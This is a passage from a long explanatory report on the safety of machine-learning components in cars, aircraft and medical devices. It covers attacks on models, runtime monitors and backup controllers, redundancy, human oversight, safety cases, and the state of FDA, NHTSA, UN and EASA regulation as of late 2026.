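Developers who patch a model would still not know whether they had removed the weakness or only its known examples. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that it is unclear how to check that a "patched" model works as well as the old one and no longer has the same vulnerability. One reason is that an input altered to fool one model often fools another trained for the same task. Certified robustness can rule out attacks that change an input by less than a stated amount, but attackers can make larger changes.

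A fix can reach a whole fleet quickly, as Waymo's school-bus update showed, but it has to be developed first. Returning to an earlier version works if the last update introduced the weakness, but not if every version has it.

An organisation can also stop using the model. Microsoft did this in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, after some of them deliberately corrupted it. A hospital could switch off a sepsis score and rely on its staff, though patients would lose any benefit from the alerts. But a driverless car cannot drive without its perception model, so switching off the model means taking the whole fleet off the road.

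### What organisations do in practice

Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking. At each one they spoke to a machine learning developer and to someone responsible for security. Three organisations secured their machine learning systems and 22 did not, while three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

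The team also asked which attack would harm each organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose theft, four chose models with backdoors, and two chose altered digital inputs. None chose altered physical objects. The team suggested this may be because none of the organisations had physical products such as cars or drones.

Some security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already hardened against such attacks. A respondent whose organisation bought machine learning as an online service expected the supplier to handle security. This is risky for a customised model, because the supplier never sees the customer's data or the final model.

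The interviews are useful as history, but they cannot show how common these problems are today. The sample was small and not random. The counts also contain a mistake, since the list of sectors and the list of most feared attacks each add up to 29 organisations instead of 28.

Later evidence suggests that awareness remained low. Appel cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24 percent had heard of none of the common attacks they were asked about. Neither study measured how well hospitals, car makers or aircraft makers protect the models in their critical systems.

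### What infrastructure operators need

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the assumptions behind AI security research with conditions in energy, water, transport, health care and other essential services. Their August 2026 preprint draws on 226 sources. Researchers typically test a model offline, with full access to it and good data. Operators often cannot inspect a supplier's model, have little time for testing, and must keep the service running while they investigate.

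The review lists assurances that operators need and that research prototypes often lack:

- a limit on how long it takes to detect a problem
- a safe way to continue without the model
- records that an auditor can check
- information about where the model and its data came from
- a procedure for isolating a suspect model
- a clear decision about who is in charge during an incident.

The team also argues that researchers should measure the time from the start of a problem until the system is safe again, because operators need to know it. Researchers usually report how fast or how accurately a detector works instead. Suppose a detector notices within one minute that someone is tampering with a sepsis model. Staff then need 20 minutes to confirm the alarm and 30 to get permission to switch the model off. If the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, each patient would get at least three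 unreliable scores in those 51 minutes. A detector ten times as fast would shorten the 51 minutes by only 54 seconds.

Switching the model off automatically would save much more time, but false alarms would leave the ward without sepsis alerts. The FDA recommends checking that security measures do not create new safety risks, and vice versa.

The review covers large general-purpose systems, such as language models that advise power grid operators, so its conclusions apply only partly to small models such as a sepsis score or pedestrian detector. The problems with suppliers, testing time and responsibility are much the same for both. The review synthesises publications rather than counting incidents. It found only 23 sources on how AI failures spread between systems, and describes this evidence as sparse.

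### Are academic attacks realistic?

Researchers disagree about how much the attacks in academic papers matter outside the laboratory. Critics say that many of these attacks require more access to the model than real attackers would have, or more effort than they would make. Appel reports that several research groups have found that the threats in papers differ greatly from those practitioners face. Most papers on attacks study altered inputs to a single model, but practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft, and their models are parts of larger systems. Apruzzese and colleagues, whom Appel cites, argue that security is mainly a matter of economics. For example, an attacker who can stop a hospital's computers with ordinary ransomware has little reason to study its sepsis model.

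The known incidents mostly support the critics. The FDA's examples of the danger to patients are the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals around the world, and a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Neither was an attack on a learned model. Siva Kumar and colleagues name Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies that had faced attacks on their models, but three of their four references are to research. The exception is Tay, a chatbot that could not physically injure anyone. The altered stop signs were also a demonstration by researchers.

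However, attacks may go unrecognised, which makes a lack of recorded attacks weaker evidence. An altered sign leaves no malware or suspicious login, so investigators might treat the resulting crash as an ordinary perception error. Appel also reports that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, but gives no number and does not separate physical attacks from digital ones.

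The main reply to the critics is that designers of critical systems have to prepare for capable attackers before the first attack. Regulators already take this approach with ordinary software. UNECE requires car makers to assess every threat on its list, whether or not anyone has carried it out. Waiting for evidence of attacks would be especially dangerous with a fleet of identical cars, because the first successful attack might work on all of them.

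A shared model also lowers the cost of an attack per target. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a reliable way to fool one driving model. Few attackers would spend that much to mislead a single car, but if the method works on a fleet of 4,000, the cost is $250 per car. Someone would still have to place the altered objects where the cars drive, which limits the scale of a physical attack but not of one that poisons a dataset or tampers with a base model.

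Both sides have a point, and a threat analysis can account for both because it rates attacks by feasibility as well as harm. The most feasible attacks on a hospital are probably those on its ordinary computers and accounts, so it should protect these and its training records before guarding against carefully altered laboratory values. A maker of driverless cars has less reason to put altered inputs last, because anyone can reach a road sign.

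## How do engineers limit the harm a model can do?

Engineers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still restrict what it does. They can let simpler software overrule it, add a second system that works differently, limit the conditions in which it runs, or ask a person to supervise it. Each measure makes safety depend partly on something other than the model, which then has to work when the model fails.

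### A simple controller that can take over

In a design called the Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the machine most of the time. A runtime monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a limit and, if it is, hands control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as complex as its developers like, but it controls the machine only while the monitor allows it. The backup can be much less capable, and might only brake a car or hold a drone in a hover.

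Choosing the limit is hard because the monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling towards a wall at 100 mph and only two feet away. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and that its brakes can always slow it by 6 metres per second squared. Allow half a second for the next check and for the brakes to take effect. The distance the car needs is:

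v × t + v² / 2a = 20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 43.3 metres

A lorry is standing in the lane, and the learned planner has not recognised it:

1. At 60 metres, the planner commands a constant speed. A radar measures the distance, which is more than 43.3 metres, so the monitor lets the command through.
2. The monitor repeats the check every tenth of a second. At 44 metres it still does nothing.
3. At the next check the distance is 42 metres. The monitor blocks the planner, and the backup applies full braking.
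4. The brakes take 0.4 seconds to act, during which the car covers another 8 metres.
5. The car needs 33.3 of the remaining 34 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 0.7 metres from the lorry.
6. The backup keeps control until a separate condition allows the planner to resume. Otherwise control could switch back and forth.

The calculation does not involve the planner. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the backup gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This is a considerable advantage for a customised model, which its owner may retrain often. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

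The result depends on the brakes and the radar. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the same car would hit the lorry at about 25 mph. The monitor also needs its own source of information. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a neural network that uses camera images to estimate the position of a taxiing aircraft relative to the runway's centreline. If the centreline markings were obscured and the monitor relied on the network's estimate, the same error would affect both.

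The US Air Force already uses such a backup, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on the F-16. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. As an instructor in another aircraft radioed for the third time for the student to recover, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a person, so the rescue is evidence for the backup design but not for any learned model.

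A backup also needs a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, and Hobbs and colleagues note that an aeroplane can fly in a safe circle. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks during operation instead of requiring the backup to be verified in advance, but the design still needs a precise definition of what is unsafe. That definition is hard to give for a sepsis score because no simple calculation shows that a low score is wrong. A monitor can therefore detect missing data or a broken connection, but not most missed cases.

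### Missed dangers and needless stops

A more cautious monitor is less likely to intervene too late but more likely to intervene unnecessarily. If the designers of the braking system assumed that the road was always wet, the limit would rise from 43 to 60 metres. The car would then brake for many obstacles that the planner was about to deal with anyway, and a driver behind might not expect it.

To define a needless intervention, the developers of Auto GCAS asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they classed a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the jet could still avoid the ground. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The requirements therefore put preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and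 not interfering. The right balance between preventing accidents and avoiding needless interventions depends on the machine, since a lift door that reopens for no reason delays its passengers by only a few seconds.

Monitors for learned models are harder to specify because there is often no physical limit to check. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people connected with five companies, including a car maker and a developer of automated driving. Five of the ten had trouble defining what a monitor should measure. One asked which score would show that a classification was correct. Engineers can find a threshold by testing, but Zheng and colleagues stress that it is not a formal guarantee.

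Four interviewees could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. One said the supplier would not disclose the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictions. An organisation that plans to customise a model it buys could ask for access in the purchase contract, while it still has some bargaining power.

Computing power is another constraint, since a monitor in a car has to run on a small computer without delaying anything else. Mohseni and colleagues cite a method that runs a steering network 128 times for each estimate of its uncertainty.

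One interviewee also reported that a second opinion lowered the share of real objects the system detected. Suppose that a detector finds 99 percent of pedestrians, and that the monitor wrongly rejects 2 percent of its correct detections. If the car ignores rejected detections, the share it finds is:

0.99 × 0.98 = 0.97

The car now misses three pedestrians in 100 instead of one. If it slows down after every rejection, it misses fewer but makes more needless stops. The car's response to a rejection therefore matters as much as the monitor's accuracy.

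The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, because there were only ten, two of them with academics, and the companies suggested the participants. They do show that a lot of work remains after engineers put a monitor around a model they cannot verify, which is the standard approach. One interviewee objected that this had moved safety from the model to the monitor, when it should come from both.

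### Two channels that fail together

Redundancy means giving the same task to several channels, such as a camera system and a radar system that can each detect an obstacle. Suppose that each channel misses one danger in 10,000 and also brakes in one harmless situation in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the result depends on how the channels vote:

| Arrangement | Dangers missed | Needless braking |
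|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, either can brake | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, both must agree | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three channels, two must agree | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

The figure of one in 100 million is almost never realistic, because some causes affect both channels. Assume that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance that both miss the same danger is then:

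0.1 × 0.0001 + (0.9 × 0.0001)² = 0.00001 + 0.0000000081

The resulting risk is about one in 100,000, a thousand times higher than if the channels were independent. The second channel makes the system ten times safer than one channel alone, instead of 10,000 times safer. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help. Reducing the shared fraction of failures from a tenth to a hundredth would cut the risk to about one in a million.

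The tenth is only an assumption, and the shared part could be much larger for learned models, because two copies of the same network give the same wrong answer to the same image. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to every identical copy. The usual defence is design diversity, which means using channels that work in different ways.

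Two networks with different structures are not diverse enough if both were trained on the same photographs, because their training leaves out the same situations. Different sensors and separately collected data should help more. Even then, a single cause can make both channels fail, like the heavy rain in the earlier example of a camera and a radar.

### A narrow operational design domain

Developers can also keep a model away from the cases it handles badly. In an earlier example, a diagnostic model missed 2.1 cases per 1,000 at a hospital where a tenth of the patients had several other illnesses. Suppose the hospital sends these harder cases straight to a doctor, and that its screening catches nine out of ten of them. With the same miss rates as before (one in 10,000 for ordinary patients, one in 50 for the harder cases), the model's overall rate falls to:

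(0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.02) / 0.91 ≈ 0.0003, or 0.3 misses per 1,000

The hospital has made the model's work about seven times safer without changing any of its parameters. However, the patients with the most complex illnesses get no help from the model, and doctors need time to see them.

Restricting a model to easier conditions helps only if the harder ones are recognised. Two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta even though the company had restricted driving on roads that might flood. The difficulty begins in development, when someone has to define the design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Three of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed were unsure what domain their training data should cover. Others found requirements such as "varying weather conditions" too vague to collect data for, because nobody had decided how much rain, snow or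 darkness to include. Heyn and colleagues also found that the design domain could depend on which data were available, although the domain should be decided first. A domain chosen to fit the data may leave out conditions that the customer's cars or patients will meet.

### Why a person is a weak last barrier

Evidence from medicine suggests that human supervisors' errors are far from independent of the model's. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

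| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is probably smaller in clinics, because the suggestions in the experiment did not come from a real model, the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But the experiment shows that even very experienced readers can follow bad advice.

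A model can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another study in the review, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers found a median of 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent when they used the AI. If the AI misses ten cancers in 100, readers unaffected by it would miss about three of those ten, while readers affected as much as those in the study would miss about six. The study was small and contained an unusually large number of errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

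Training does not reliably protect physicians from a model's wrong advice. In a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

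Doctors can still do better overall with AI. In the MASAI trial, screening with AI found more cancers than screening without it. A hospital can reasonably accept some over-reliance on AI if doctors get better results with it, but it should not count the doctor as an independent check when it estimates the risk.

### Does supervision wear away skill?

A supervisor also needs to be able to do the job without the model. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues examined this in four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared procedures done without AI before and after the introduction. The 19 endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 procedures afterwards.

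A fall of a fifth in three months would be alarming if the AI caused it. But Sánchez notes that the study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of procedures before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Inexperienced endoscopists did so in 31.9 percent before, 39.5 percent with AI and 36.3 percent after, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the patients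 and other factors.

The two results do not quite contradict each other. The Norwegian team counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, whereas much of the benefit of AI in an earlier trial came from finding smaller adenomas, so the team's figures might not show a loss of skill at finding tiny growths. The Norwegian endoscopists also knew they were in a study and may have looked more carefully. Loss of skill is a plausible risk but not yet an established effect, and hospitals should measure it.

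### Better jobs for the supervisor

A model becomes harder to supervise as it improves. Suppose a test driver watches a car that averages 25 mph and needs help once every 5,000 miles. The driver acts once every 200 hours, or about every five working weeks. If the car becomes ten times better, the driver acts about once a year. A person with so little to do will find it hard to stay alert, as Uber's operator in Tempe illustrates, and will get almost no practice at taking over.

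Drivers also have little time to take over. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take control travels about 156 metres in that time.

Designers should therefore not make a person the last barrier against a fast-moving hazard. The F-16 instructor saw the dive and understood it, but could only shout into a radio. Only the automatic system could act in time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a test aircraft with several barriers. A filter corrects unsafe commands from a neural network, and a separate monitor transfers control to a safety pilot if the aircraft breaks a set limit. The pilot can also take over at any time. The weakness is that the crew can switch the filter off or change its settings.

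People oversee a model better when they have time to decide and can check its output easily. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a mammogram within seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests that this effort may explain why access to the language model GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores on difficult cases (76 percent with it, 74 percent without), although the model alone scored 92 percent.

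A clinic could also ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's, so that the model cannot influence it. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians overrule a system and testing how well they work without it. These ideas are reasonable but largely untested, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports no consensus on the best way for endoscopists and AI to work together. For remote supervision of cars, a simple improvement would be to require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, even if one supervisor has said it is not one.

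### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It shows how the model, the monitor, the second channel, the restrictions and the supervisor are supposed to work together. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product.

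AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published as guidance, covers the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide standard patterns for the argument and a process for collecting evidence. The process has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the scope of the argument.
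2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it on internal data.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, and that AMLAS applies to models trained in advance on labelled examples. AMLAS therefore does not directly cover a model that keeps learning while in use.

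For the braking car described above, a very short safety case might claim that the car will not hit stationary obstacles on dry roads at up to 45 mph:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The planner brakes for nearly all obstacles | Tests on data kept out of training | Obstacles missing from the data |
| The radar detects the obstacles the planner misses | Track tests with many objects | Objects that reflect radar poorly |
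| The backup stops the car in time | The calculation, plus brake tests | Less grip than the calculation assumes |
| The car drives only on dry roads | Weather data and road sensors | A wet patch under trees |

Suppose that the planner misses one obstacle in 10,000, the radar misses one in 1,000, and the road is too slippery 1 percent of the time despite the restriction. If these are independent, the chance of hitting an obstacle is about:

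0.0001 × (0.001 + 0.01) = 0.0000011, or one in 900,000

Grip accounts for ten-elevenths of the risk, so a better radar would hardly change the result. The argument also leaves out a shared cause, because rain can both make the road slippery and blur the camera. If the planner misses one obstacle in 1,000 on slippery roads, those roads alone contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the risk. Most of the safety depends on the claim about dry roads.

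Real safety cases are long, even for systems with a narrow use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, to SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. The result was a large document, even with a minimal operational design domain. The team found that simulated data were particularly weak as examples of scenes without pedestrians, probably because real streets contain far more things that a model can mistake for a person. The whole team also had to agree on the formula for choosing between trained models because it contained important trade-offs, which could include how many needless stops to accept to avoid missing one pedestrian.

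When engineers retrain a model, they have to repeat most of this work, starting with the data. The proof for a separate braking backup remains valid as long as the brakes, speeds and roads do not change, so engineers have good reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on the backup.

A fair objection to safety cases is that a company may decide to sell a product first and write the argument for its safety afterwards. Its engineers can then choose evidence that supports the argument and describe each gap as acceptable. SMIRK's developers wrote the safety case for their own system and judged the evidence sufficient. According to earlier work they cite, it is an open question how to tell when a safety case has covered a particular concern well enough.

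The main defence of a written safety argument is that critics can see its assumptions and challenge them. A reviewer of the braking example could ask for data on how often the roads are wet, which might not occur to someone reading a list of passed tests. Borg and colleagues published both the software and the full safety case for SMIRK, so anyone can review it this way. This works only if the reviewers are independent and can stop the product. With MCAS, nobody with the power to object made Boeing properly test its assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

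## What do regulators and courts now demand?

As of December 2026, most of the binding rules for learned models are older rules for medical devices, vehicles and aircraft. Regulators have published a lot about machine learning specifically, but most of it is guidance, drafts or law that does not apply yet. A company can depart from guidance if it shows another way to meet the binding rule, and drafts create no duties.

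| Sector | Binding | Guidance or voluntary standard | Draft, or not yet in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | US and EU device law, including US approval of planned changes | FDA guidance on change plans and decision-support software | FDA ideas on generative AI; a US Senate draft; EU AI Act duties |
| Cars | US recall law and crash reporting; state permits | ISO/PAS 8800 | Bills in the US House; NHTSA proposals; UN Regulation 185 |
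| Aviation | Existing certification rules | FAA roadmap; EASA concept paper | EASA's AI proposal; ARP6983/ED-324 |

### Medicine: clearance by similarity

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that its own device is substantially equivalent. This means the new device must have the same intended use and be as safe and effective as the predicate. Any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety.

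A new type of device has no predicate. According to a BioSpace article sponsored by the research company ICON, the FDA can review such a device through a route called De Novo if its risk is low or moderate, and later makers can then use it as their predicate. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

Clearance by similarity avoids repeating expensive studies for every small improvement, but small differences can add up. Suppose the first tumour detector finds 90 percent of tumours, and each of five successors finds one percentage point fewer than its predicate. The FDA might reasonably accept each comparison, but the last device would find only 85 percent. Similarity to a predicate also does not show that either device helps patients.

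Some clinical software needs no clearance. The FDA's January 2026 guidance describes when decision-support software is not a medical device, according to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026). One condition in the law is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, which is hard to do when it comes from a neural network. A new feature or marketing claim can change whether the software counts as a device, even if the model stays the same.

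### Approving changes in advance

A device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule is awkward for a model that the manufacturer wants to retrain every year, so the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

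FDA guidance divides such a plan into three parts. For software that reads mammograms, they might look like this:

1. **Description of changes.** The maker may retrain the model once a year on images from five named types of scanner.
2. **Protocol.** The maker tests each new version on 3,000 cancers that it kept out of training, and releases the version only if it finds at least as many as the old one.
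3. **Impact assessment.** The maker explains how retraining could cause harm, such as more missed cancers in dense breasts, and how the tests would reveal it.

If a new version fails, the old one stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as using the software on a different type of scan, may need a new submission.

A plan can also allow different changes at different hospitals, which makes it the closest thing in US device law to approving customisation in advance. The FDA accepted its first plans in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

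The main risk is that reviewers approve the tests before anyone has seen the results. If the 3,000 cancers include few small ones, every future version could get worse at finding small cancers and still pass. US law limits one kind of drift by requiring a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under the plan.

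### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models to produce content such as text or images. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal powers for everything it discusses. It does not change the requirements for models that score sepsis risk or read mammograms.

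Reviewers of ordinary software can ask for tests on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA is considering a new approach for generative AI because its range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

The paper would grade risk on two scales, which Mondaq (2026) describes in detail. One is how much the software does by itself. It has four positions:

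- information that directs no action, such as a risk score for future heart disease
- information that directs an action, such as strongly worded advice to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The other scale measures how much harm a wrong output could cause. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

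This is sensible, but the first scale depends on how much protection a supervisor provides. In the mammography experiment described earlier, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, so the FDA should be cautious about lowering a risk grade because a clinician is supervising. Covington also notes that the paper does not explain how much evidence each combination would require, or how the combinations match the existing device classes.

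The FDA is considering a two-phase approach to assessing devices, modelled on how doctors qualify. The first phase, benchmarking, resembles a written exam and tests clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. In the second, clinical confirmation, the maker could run the device on past cases, run it alongside normal care without anyone acting on its output, or hold a randomised trial. The maker would test the finished product, not only the foundation model inside it.

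The comparison with doctors is limited, because exams work partly on the basis that a person who can answer difficult questions can usually answer easy ones too, whereas a model can fail on an easy case that the test didn't cover. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA does not explain how makers should derive the pass marks, although this arguably has to be settled before anyone discusses the tests.

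The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, partly because a supplier can update a foundation model after the device is on sale. Manufacturers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real cases, and watch for declining performance. Lenz notes that FDA guidance has allowed a similar trade-off for other devices, but that the agency has been reluctant to use it and may need new legal powers to require the monitoring.

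The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Formal policy may be years away. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and that key guidance followed only years after a 2021 action plan.

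A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The Senate committee accepted comments until 1 December.

### Cars in the United States

US car makers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard tests whether driving software can drive safely. Federal regulators act mostly after release. A company that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A defect can lead to a recall even if it has injured no one, as with Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones.

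A 2021 NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its reports that the San Francisco pedestrian had been dragged. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used this power to suspend Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and ban Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026.

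The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to autonomous vehicle safety, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Under a January 2026 draft, makers would have to submit a safety case to NHTSA but could certify it themselves, Smart Cities Dive reports. The draft would also stop states from regulating vehicles with a safety case on file, with a possible exception for rules on vehicles already in use.

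A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11, according to Congress Docket. A broader vehicle bill passed its committee by 48 to 1. Neither is known to have become law. In June, the House was considering a separate framework for driverless commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

A mandatory safety case would make companies write down their assumptions, but with self-certification they would not need an independent reviewer to accept them. Restricting the states would also weaken the authorities that have most visibly taken driverless cars off the road.

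NHTSA's recent proposals mostly remove requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for some automated cars, as reported in Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. An October proposal would drop the requirement for manual light controls and set standards for optional cyan lamps that identify a car as self-driving, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). These changes are reasonable for a car with no driver's seat, but they do not require any test of its driving. NHTSA also plans to ask the public how it should assess driving performance, which is a very early step towards a rule.

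Driverless trucks are already exempt from one rule. Truck drivers must put warning triangles on the road when they stop on a highway shoulder, which a driverless truck cannot do. Since 7 October 2026, these trucks have been allowed to use warning beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026). A truck drivers' association objected that the beacons may not work if the truck is on its side. The regulator replied that triangles can also fall over, and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often.

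### The UN rules and ISO/PAS 8800

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two documents on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including EU members, Britain and Japan. The other document, a global technical regulation, is for a wider group that includes the United States, but each country has to turn it into national law before it is binding there.

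Regulation 185 is still a draft. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026). It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that this would take about a month.

Under the new framework, a maker must:

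- run a safety management system that auditors check
- show that its simulations are credible, and test on tracks and real roads as well
- show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human
- record safety data in the vehicle, and monitor and report performance after release.

Comparing a new system with a competent human is the hardest of these demands to meet. Proving a lower death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving or more, which no maker has before its first approval, so authorities will have to rely largely on audits, simulations and tests of selected situations. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a beginning and not definitive validation of the technology.

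ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives engineers more detailed guidance on the models themselves. It builds on two car safety standards, ISO 26262, which covers harm caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without one. Developers turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, such as how many night-time images of pedestrians they need. They then test the model, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and monitor the model in use.

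The document is voluntary. It is also provisional, because ISO must eventually turn a publicly available specification (PAS) into a full standard or withdraw it. It corrects one mismatch in ISO 26262 by treating data as something to engineer and check. However, it sets no general minimum accuracy for pedestrian detectors, and it cannot supply a complete definition of a pedestrian, which nobody has yet written.

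### Aviation

An aircraft maker that wants to use a learned model must satisfy the existing certification rules, and the guidance on how to do so is unfinished. EASA published its first formal AI proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Consultation ended in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, which lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped draft the proposal.

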